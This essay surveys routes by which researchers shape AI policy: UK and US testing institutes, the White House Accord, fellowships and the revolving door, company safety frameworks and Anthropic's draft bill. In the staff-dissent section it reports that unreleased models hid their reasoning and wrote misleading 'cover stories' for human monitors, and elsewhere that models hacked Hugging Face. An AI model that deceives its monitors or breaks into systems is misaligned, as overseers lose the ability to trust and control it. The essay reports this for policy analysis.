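Governments have also set up research bodies where a scientist can work on AI without becoming a general policy official. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best-documented resources. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, over £15 million for research grants and priority access to public supercomputers. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, with a special allowance making up about half of the pay at the top of that range. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most US government office staff, was capped at $195,200 that year.

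The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and gives the results to the developers and to government. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect. In December 2025 it published a report on two years of testing, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the findings as a shared evidence base for government. It is harder to find a decision that the findings changed. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute will also help to plan how the government contains incidents involving AI agents, so its staff will work close to the policy, but a minister's announcement doesn't show who proposed each measure.

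British testers can only test what the companies give them. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. News organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement is. Two weeks later the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new funding equals nearly two years of the institute's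 current budget but doesn't give it a right to see the models.

The institute has also changed leaders. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in mid-2026. By the end of November, its directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung gave up two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, at the end of September for personal reasons.

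The American counterpart began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's term for all AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. That would pay about 50 people at the top of the General Schedule, with nothing left for computers.

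In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. He lasted four days. The administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* (2026). A Commerce official, however, thanked Burns and said the department had decided to choose someone else, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months, as Axios first reported in July in *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency and is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director.

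Staff can keep doing good research under these conditions and still lose influence. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The White House then planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official told The Information that the reason was coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that politicians might alter or tone down the findings to please the industry, while others thought that being nearer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right. A researcher who wants to change a decision may achieve more with a private finding that reaches the president's advisers than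 with a public one that nobody in power reads, but Congress, rival companies and other scientists can't check the private finding.

The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024 with plans for more than 140 staff, has legal powers, whereas British and American testers have to rely on persuasion. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Act's timetable also allows the Commission to fine developers from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outside researchers had an unusually direct role in the Office's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts, many of them academics, chaired the groups that wrote it. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, so the people who drafted it have influenced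 how companies meet a legal duty.

### The White House Accord

Persuasion can move quickly when it comes from the president. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of safety commitments. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and it had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, officials and the companies agreed on dates.

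The Accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company's own controls should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

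| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates come from a White House statement summarised in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Few governments have gone from a first announcement to deadlines for outside audits in ten weeks, and Congress almost never works that fast.

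The officials could move so fast because they weren't making law. The Accord has no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they should test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He linked the new task force to it, but nothing he had released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the commitments, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, though Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

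Its defenders reasonably argue that banks and public companies already rely on independent audits, and that detailed government standards for AI could go out of date within months. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with the industry. But those regulators could punish a bank that refused to take part. If a company misses the January date, the administration can complain or use some unrelated power against it, as the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June suggests it might.

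Trump had also relied on voluntary agreement in June, when he issued an order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In August officials and the leading companies met at the White House to settle how these reviews would work, but the government kept the resulting framework private and smaller AI companies objected (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Because the framework was private, researchers outside the government and the largest companies couldn't criticise its contents.

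Researchers can influence the details the Accord leaves open, including what the "minimum internal standards" are, who the auditors are and which tests they run. Most of the people who decide these details work for the companies. A government researcher can advise on the details, but an official who finds a company's standard too weak has no rule to cite.

### Ways in

Federal hiring is slow enough to put off a scientist with other offers. Candidates often wait months for an answer, and a security clearance can take more than a year. Agencies also have strict formatting rules for applications, and most federal jobs require US citizenship. People usually reach the White House after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank.

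Fellowships let researchers enter government without much of the usual hiring wait. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists, most of them with doctorates, in Congress and federal agencies since 1973, normally for a year. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Fellows cost the host office little or nothing, which is a large part of their appeal to a committee that can't afford an AI expert.

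Secondments are another route, suited to more senior people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow a specialist from a university or think tank, which usually keeps paying the person's salary. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior posts in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2022 and used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, then a senior CSET researcher, to help write AI policy. According to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and the federal government reimbursed it monthly. He kept a post to return to, and the White House avoided the normal hiring process.

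It's harder to say how much these programmes change careers. The science association reports that about half of its fellows go on working in policy, but some would have done so anyway, since applicants already want to work in policy. A fair test would compare where fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection were five years later. Lists of successful alumni are weaker evidence. 80,000 Hours mentions that people who took a governance course by the training nonprofit BlueDot Impact have gone on to RAND, CSET, GovAI and CAISI, but to judge the odds, an applicant also needs to know how many went elsewhere.

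Researchers also commonly enter government by following a boss. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and when a senior researcher gets an appointment, junior colleagues sometimes get entry-level political jobs in the same office. Campaign work can also lead to a congressional job if the candidate wins. Both routes depend heavily on elections, so they suit people who would be happy to stay at the think tank or return to their old job if their side loses.

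### The argument over privately funded fellows

A private donor who pays for a fellow helps to choose who works in a government office. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to several federal agencies about the secondments and other AI fellows. He argued that the fellows might be shaping policy to benefit "their organizations' funders and not the American people", and that large AI companies were using them to hold back competitors.

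Buchanan's case is the most detailed example. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding at the time. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In the White House, Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

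His reply addresses the charge that donors gave him orders. The newspaper found no evidence of that, and noted that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Selection is the more serious worry. If one foundation pays for most of the AI specialists who can take a temporary government job, officials will hear that foundation's favourite ideas more often, even if every specialist is honest. A conflict-of-interest rule wouldn't fix that, because no individual has a conflict.

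Selection is also hard to demonstrate from a single policy. Trump's first administration had already blacklisted Chinese companies such as Huawei, so the government was moving towards chip controls before Buchanan arrived, and the controls cost Nvidia and other American companies sales. Noticeable differences between bills from offices with funded fellows and bills from similar offices without them would be better evidence. Congressional committees hire few technical experts because they have little money for them, so a simple remedy would be for Congress to fund more of these jobs, which would reduce the need for donor-funded experts. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so people who take 80,000 Hours' advice on government careers should know that it has shared a funder with some of the fellowships and several of the recommended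 think tanks.

### The revolving door

People move between most of the bodies in this section and the companies that government oversees, a pattern called the revolving door. Others enter these bodies from universities and nonprofits.

| Person | Before | Government post | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Led the governance team at OpenAI | UK prime minister's AI adviser; chief technology officer, AI Security Institute | Vice-chair of the institute; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
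| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher | Head of safety, US AI Safety Institute | Alignment Research Center; board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | First director, US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET | Senior White House posts | Chief executive of RAND |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | White House AI czar | President's council of science advisers |

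The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports Leung's new posts. Sacks had to leave because he was a "special government employee", a status that lets outsiders work for the government for only a limited number of days a year.

The leaders of the government bodies in this section also tend to come from outside government. Of five leaders AISI listed in mid-2026, four had come from AI companies, universities or investing, and Beaumont had come from another government agency. Two of the four leaders of Trump's task force came from the technology business, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Emil Michael was chief business officer at Uber. These tiny samples of prominent people don't show how often an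 ordinary analyst moves between a ministry and a company. AISI says its technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories but gives no breakdown.

Governments want people from the industry because they know things that career officials don't. A former OpenAI manager, for example, knows how a company decides that a model is ready and can tell when its answers to a regulator are evasive. The worry is regulatory capture, in which officials bend rules in the industry's favor because they used to work there or hope to work there next. A move between industry and government doesn't by itself prove expertise or capture. The evidence would have to come from what the person did in office, such as whether a tester went easier on a former employer's model, and that is difficult to establish when the tests are confidential.

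Burns's four days at the US centre show that a researcher can also lose a post because of an industry background. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The same administration was comfortable with officials from Uber and Andreessen Horowitz, so it can't have objected to business experience as such. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon, and its former staff suffered for the company's bad relations with the White House. Researchers who plan to spend a few years at an AI company before going into government, a route 80,000 Hours recommended in 2019, are also relying on the company still being on good terms with whoever is president when they apply.

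Policies can outlast the officials who started them if a colleague stays to continue the work. When Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan were leaving the White House in 2026, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on their campaign to override state AI laws, according to Axios. He had worked with them to win support in Congress for their AI policies. The US testing centre, by contrast, lost Burns after four days and Fall after three months in 2026, too soon for either to train a successor.

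## Company posts: shaping what AI developers do

By the time government testers see a model, its developer has made most of the decisions about it, including how much computing power to use for training, which dangers to test for, whether its own staff may already use the model, and who outside the company will get access. The California, New York and EU laws cover some of these decisions, but they let developers decide much of what goes into their safety plans. Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (October 2024) that decisions about advanced AI are often "not determined by regulation, but rather up to the people at the company".

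Some of these decisions never lead to a public product. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using a stronger unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, generating data and running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). US law didn't require Anthropic to get permission before using Model 2, so the model's safeguards depended mostly on what people inside the company had argued for.

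### From a warning to a release rule

A release decision often starts with a test result and an internal memo on how to respond. Companies rarely publish these memos, but much of what happened next is public for Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026.

Staff had written the relevant rule long before Astra existed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sorts dangerous abilities, including cybersecurity, into levels. In the 2025 version, a model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development.

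In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 10 August it was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. A company that required proof of danger before acting could have released the model on schedule, but OpenAI wanted evidence that the danger was absent. It also introduced new safety practices. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled an old promise to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

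On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first. Someone had to decide who counted as a trusted tester, what testers had to agree to and what evidence would justify wider access. A researcher inside the company who had good answers to these policy questions in August could see them take effect in September.

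But the delay lasted only weeks, and staff memos weren't the only pressure on the company. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, so they had to reassure governments about risk while showing investors fast growth. Outsiders can't tell how much of the Astra rule came from policy staff and how much from lawyers, security engineers or Altman.

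Anthropic decided differently in the same fortnight. In a report published on 14 August, it concluded that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. No regulator told either company what to decide.

### What policy teams have changed

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months and studied how people used them. Brundage worked on that release. In 2025 OpenAI said its handling of GPT-2 reflected an approach it had since abandoned, and Brundage accused it of rewriting its safety history (Fortune, 2025). He had a practical reason to object, because staff who want another staged release can cite GPT-2 only while managers still think it was handled well.

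Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders probe a model for faults, and with driving its first several system cards. OpenAI used both for GPT-4, released in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get dangerous answers from early versions. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse such requests, and it printed some of the early answers beside the later ones in the system card, so readers could see the problems and how the company had responded.

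The evidence for his claim is Brundage's own word in a farewell post, where people tend to be generous about their teams. But colleagues who did the work with him could have contradicted it, and he credited teams rather than himself. The claim also concerns specific, dated practices, which makes it better evidence than most accounts of influence inside a company.

The practices mattered more once rivals adopted them. Anthropic (2025) noted that other leading developers had begun publishing similar documents, and warned that without a law, companies would have growing incentives to cut back on them to compete. There were already signs of cutbacks. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people started using the model.

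### Safety frameworks and the lost promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause both development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and update the policy regularly.

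Level three of the policy covered models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule this out for its new model, Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with the level-three safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft and filters for dangerous biology questions. A few people had drafted the policy in 2023, and it led the company to spend money on security almost two years later.

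OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write their own. GovAI points out that legislators later built on these documents. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because a nonprofit that tests AI models, now called METR, had been promoting the idea to several developers.

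But the people who write a company's policy can also change it. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define level four before releasing a level-three model. It changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and it still had not published a definition of level four when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic made a much bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, 29 months after making it. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and published risk reports, with provision for outside review. An appendix covers how the company's commitments relate to what competitors do.

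The change also came from an insider who cared about safety and led the work on the new version. This employee had argued for it for about a year, and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. There is a reasonable case for this view. If Anthropic alone had stopped, less careful developers might have taken the lead, and a company can do more good by keeping a modest promise than by making a drastic one that nobody expects it to keep.

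The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Part of the value of the 2023 pledge was that rivals and legislators could treat it as something a serious company would accept. Anthropic's withdrawal weakened that example, a harm that the competitive argument leaves out.

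### The AGI Readiness team

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brundage, who led the team until he resigned, concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

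OpenAI broke up the team when Brundage left. The economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others joined various teams. Brundage worked with his colleague Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team, but OpenAI dismantled that team too in February 2026, about 16 months later, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). One researcher who had worked on dangerous capability tests and the governance of AI agents left soon after Brundage, because there no longer seemed to be a place at OpenAI for such work. Earlier in 2024, the company had also disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on AI's existential dangers, after both its leaders resigned, Quartz reported.

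Brundage chose to leave OpenAI because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and a spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision. He also felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what OpenAI needed to do. Outsiders don't know how much of his advice the company followed. Moving researchers to another team can even help them, since an economist who reports to the chief economist may get more attention than one in a small advisory group.

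System cards and red teaming outlasted the team. Product managers need both finished by a set date to launch a model, so the work continues whoever is in charge. Advice about whether the company is ready for AGI has no such deadline, so executives can stop asking for it without delaying anything. A policy researcher who wants lasting influence inside a company should therefore probably try to change a step in the release process before trying to build an advisory team.

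### What staff disagreement has changed

People who think they have influence have a reason not to risk it by speaking out. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. Many of those who shared worries with it expected to lose their say in key decisions if they went public, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. This makes dissent hard to measure, since employees who stay quiet may agree with the company or may be saving their influence for later.

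Staff spoke much more openly in 2026. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and that Anthropic publicly endorsed it.

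A petition signed by company leaders is only partly dissent. This one asked the government to act but didn't ask any employer to slow down, so signatories could keep training models. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, noted this gap in his comment on the statement and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but President Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces", and the White House Accord, signed that month, set no limit on speed.

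That September an Anthropic researcher named Marks resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If he is right about seniority, the people at the top share junior researchers' worries and build the models anyway, so the problem isn't that junior researchers can't get their worries heard.

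*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Sources said these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

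OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These changes are real, but neither company attributed them to staff pressure, and the summer's hacking incidents are at least as likely to have caused them. Two dozen sources also can't show what share of the two companies' employees agrees with them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act.

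Staff have changed company decisions when large numbers of them acted together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a promise it removed in February 2025. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within a week. In both cases the company stood to lose engineers it couldn't easily replace. Policy researchers don't have that bargaining power on their own, because a company could train its next model without them.

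### Company staff as authors of law

Company staff also write proposed laws. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that proposed letting governments block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and imposing fines that rise with repeated violations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the framework's size thresholds would limit it to a handful of companies, including Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers wanted to see what the ideas would look like as a bill, so the company drafted one and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October.

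Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check AI companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The risk would also have to be foreseeable, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the law would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*; CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill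 to US lawmakers*).

Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The table follows comparisons by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. The blogger thezvi collected Bullock's remarks, along with other reactions, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

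| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' power to write detailed rules | Very strong | Almost none |
| Emergency shutdown | Easier for the government | Commerce has to convince a court |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Stricter | No licence; evaluators can certify themselves |
| Evaluators' access | Less fully specified | Continuing role and better access to information |
| Override of state laws | Narrower | Wider |

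Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, but he expected unlicensed evaluators to compete to sell the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry". He objected that states would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model, while the federal government would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would also have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does. Others complained that the company had barely updated its June ideas after a summer of AI break-ins.

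Cimino answered on 18 October. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He defended requiring a court order because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it, but he agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law, but said it was probably time to reconsider them. He also noted that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and promised proposals to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

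The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a risk is catastrophic, officials should take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He added that the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have met the thresholds, which is a serious objection because that attack was what had alarmed Congress. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, criticized the bill from the opposite side, warning that a lower bar for what counts as a frontier system could hit much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

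Anthropic's motives are hard to separate. The June restrictions had kept its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks, so it had a business reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Bullock gave a public-interest reason for the same provision, saying that a president who disliked a particular company could misuse an emergency power. The override of state laws is harder to defend on those grounds. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Anthropic had lobbied that year against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Anthropic had also endorsed the California law whose main subjects its own draft would now take away from the states.

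The company made concessions within two days of the leak, after outside criticism. Its staff had already had months to raise the same points. Company staff can also influence bills they didn't write. Semafor reported that developers and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on a separate, unreleased bill on catastrophic risks. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on that kind of bill on hold.

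### Does inside influence last?

People who favour company jobs argue that company researchers have a lot of influence because so few people share it. Brundage managed dozens of people in six years, and his teams' practices became part of how OpenAI releases models. The few people who drafted Anthropic's first framework wrote a text that rivals imitated and legislators used. Insiders are also present when an incident opens a policy window, as the Hugging Face attack did. If a careful person turns the job down, someone less careful may take it. Anthropic has long applied the same reasoning to itself, arguing that building leading models lets it take part in policy discussions in Washington and press for strong rules.

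The opposing view is that a company can withdraw this influence from its staff when it hurts the business. OpenAI could dissolve the readiness team as soon as its leader left, and Anthropic gave up the promise to pause when rivals were close. Competition also limits what a company can achieve by taking a stand. When Anthropic refused the Defense Department on safety grounds in early 2026, the department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Going public adds investors who expect growth. Staff who disagree most tend to leave, and those who stay may learn to propose only what the company will accept. They can also give the public false reassurance, as government staff can.

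The record supports parts of both views. Staff have changed how companies test and release models, and companies kept some of those changes even when they cost money, as with the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and the delay to Astra. But there is no comparable case of policy staff stopping a leading company from training a more capable model, and the written promise that came closest to requiring this is no longer in force. Someone who thinks careful release is most of what safety needs therefore has good reason to value a company job highly, while someone who thinks the companies have to stop or slow down has much less reason to expect a policy job inside one to bring that about.

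Brundage still thinks that most people should take a job at OpenAI if they can get one, and that safety and security work there is particularly valuable. He makes a partial exception for policy research, some of which he thinks people can do better from outside.

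## Universities and nonprofit institutes: how outside research reaches policy

Researchers at universities and nonprofit institutes can't delay the release of a model or put an export rule into force. Someone with that power has to read their work, ask for their advice or hire them. In 2020 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of GovAI, described two ways this happens, which lead to quite different views of the purpose of an outside researcher's job.

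### A paper or a trained person

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) starts from a two-step chain in which research produces what he calls assets, and a chief executive, a general or a head of state later uses them to make a better decision. In his "product model", the asset is a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic fits this model because everyone could see beforehand how valuable a usable vaccine would be. In AI policy, an example would be a paper that works out which records an auditor needs to check a company's safety controls.

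In Dafoe's "field building model", most of the value of research lies in the people who do it. While they write papers, researchers learn the subject, bring in colleagues from other disciplines, earn a reputation that gets them heard, and train juniors whom governments and companies can hire. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from such assets and the rest from the written answers. For technical safety research, he thought the written results counted for more, but still for less than half.

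Dafoe argues that nobody can plan far ahead. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race early. But when governments tried to bring atomic weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bargains over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few officials, which no paper from 1913 could have covered. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, who were on hand. Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that the people who had tried to write one would be better prepared.

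He doesn't conclude that researchers should neglect their papers. Governments award science grants for good research proposals, even though much of the public case for the money is that it produces trained scientists and new businesses. Similarly, trying to write good papers may be the best way to produce good advisers.

The 80% figure is Dafoe's guess, and he didn't show how he reached it. He also led an institute that trained people, so he had reason to rate training highly. His own career fits the model, since 80,000 Hours describes him as a former academic who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. But an institute's founder is not typical of the people in it, so his career is weak evidence of how a junior fellow will fare.

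Dafoe wrote in a 2020 footnote that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular problems come into focus and require a written solution. His extreme case was drafting the constitution of an important new institution. Much of AI policy has since moved toward such problems. For example, the companies that signed the White House Accord could adopt a good draft of its minimum internal standards without changes. The share he gave to papers is therefore probably too low today, at least for research on auditing and testing.

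### Experiments on whether officials use research

Both models assume that people in power will respond to evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides the best test of this, in an experiment run with a national confederation of Brazilian municipalities. At the confederation's 2016 convention for mayors about to start their terms, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor presented several studies, including a trial in Peru in which simple letters had raised tax compliance by 10%, and gave the mayors who attended a short policy brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls and asked whether they sent such letters.

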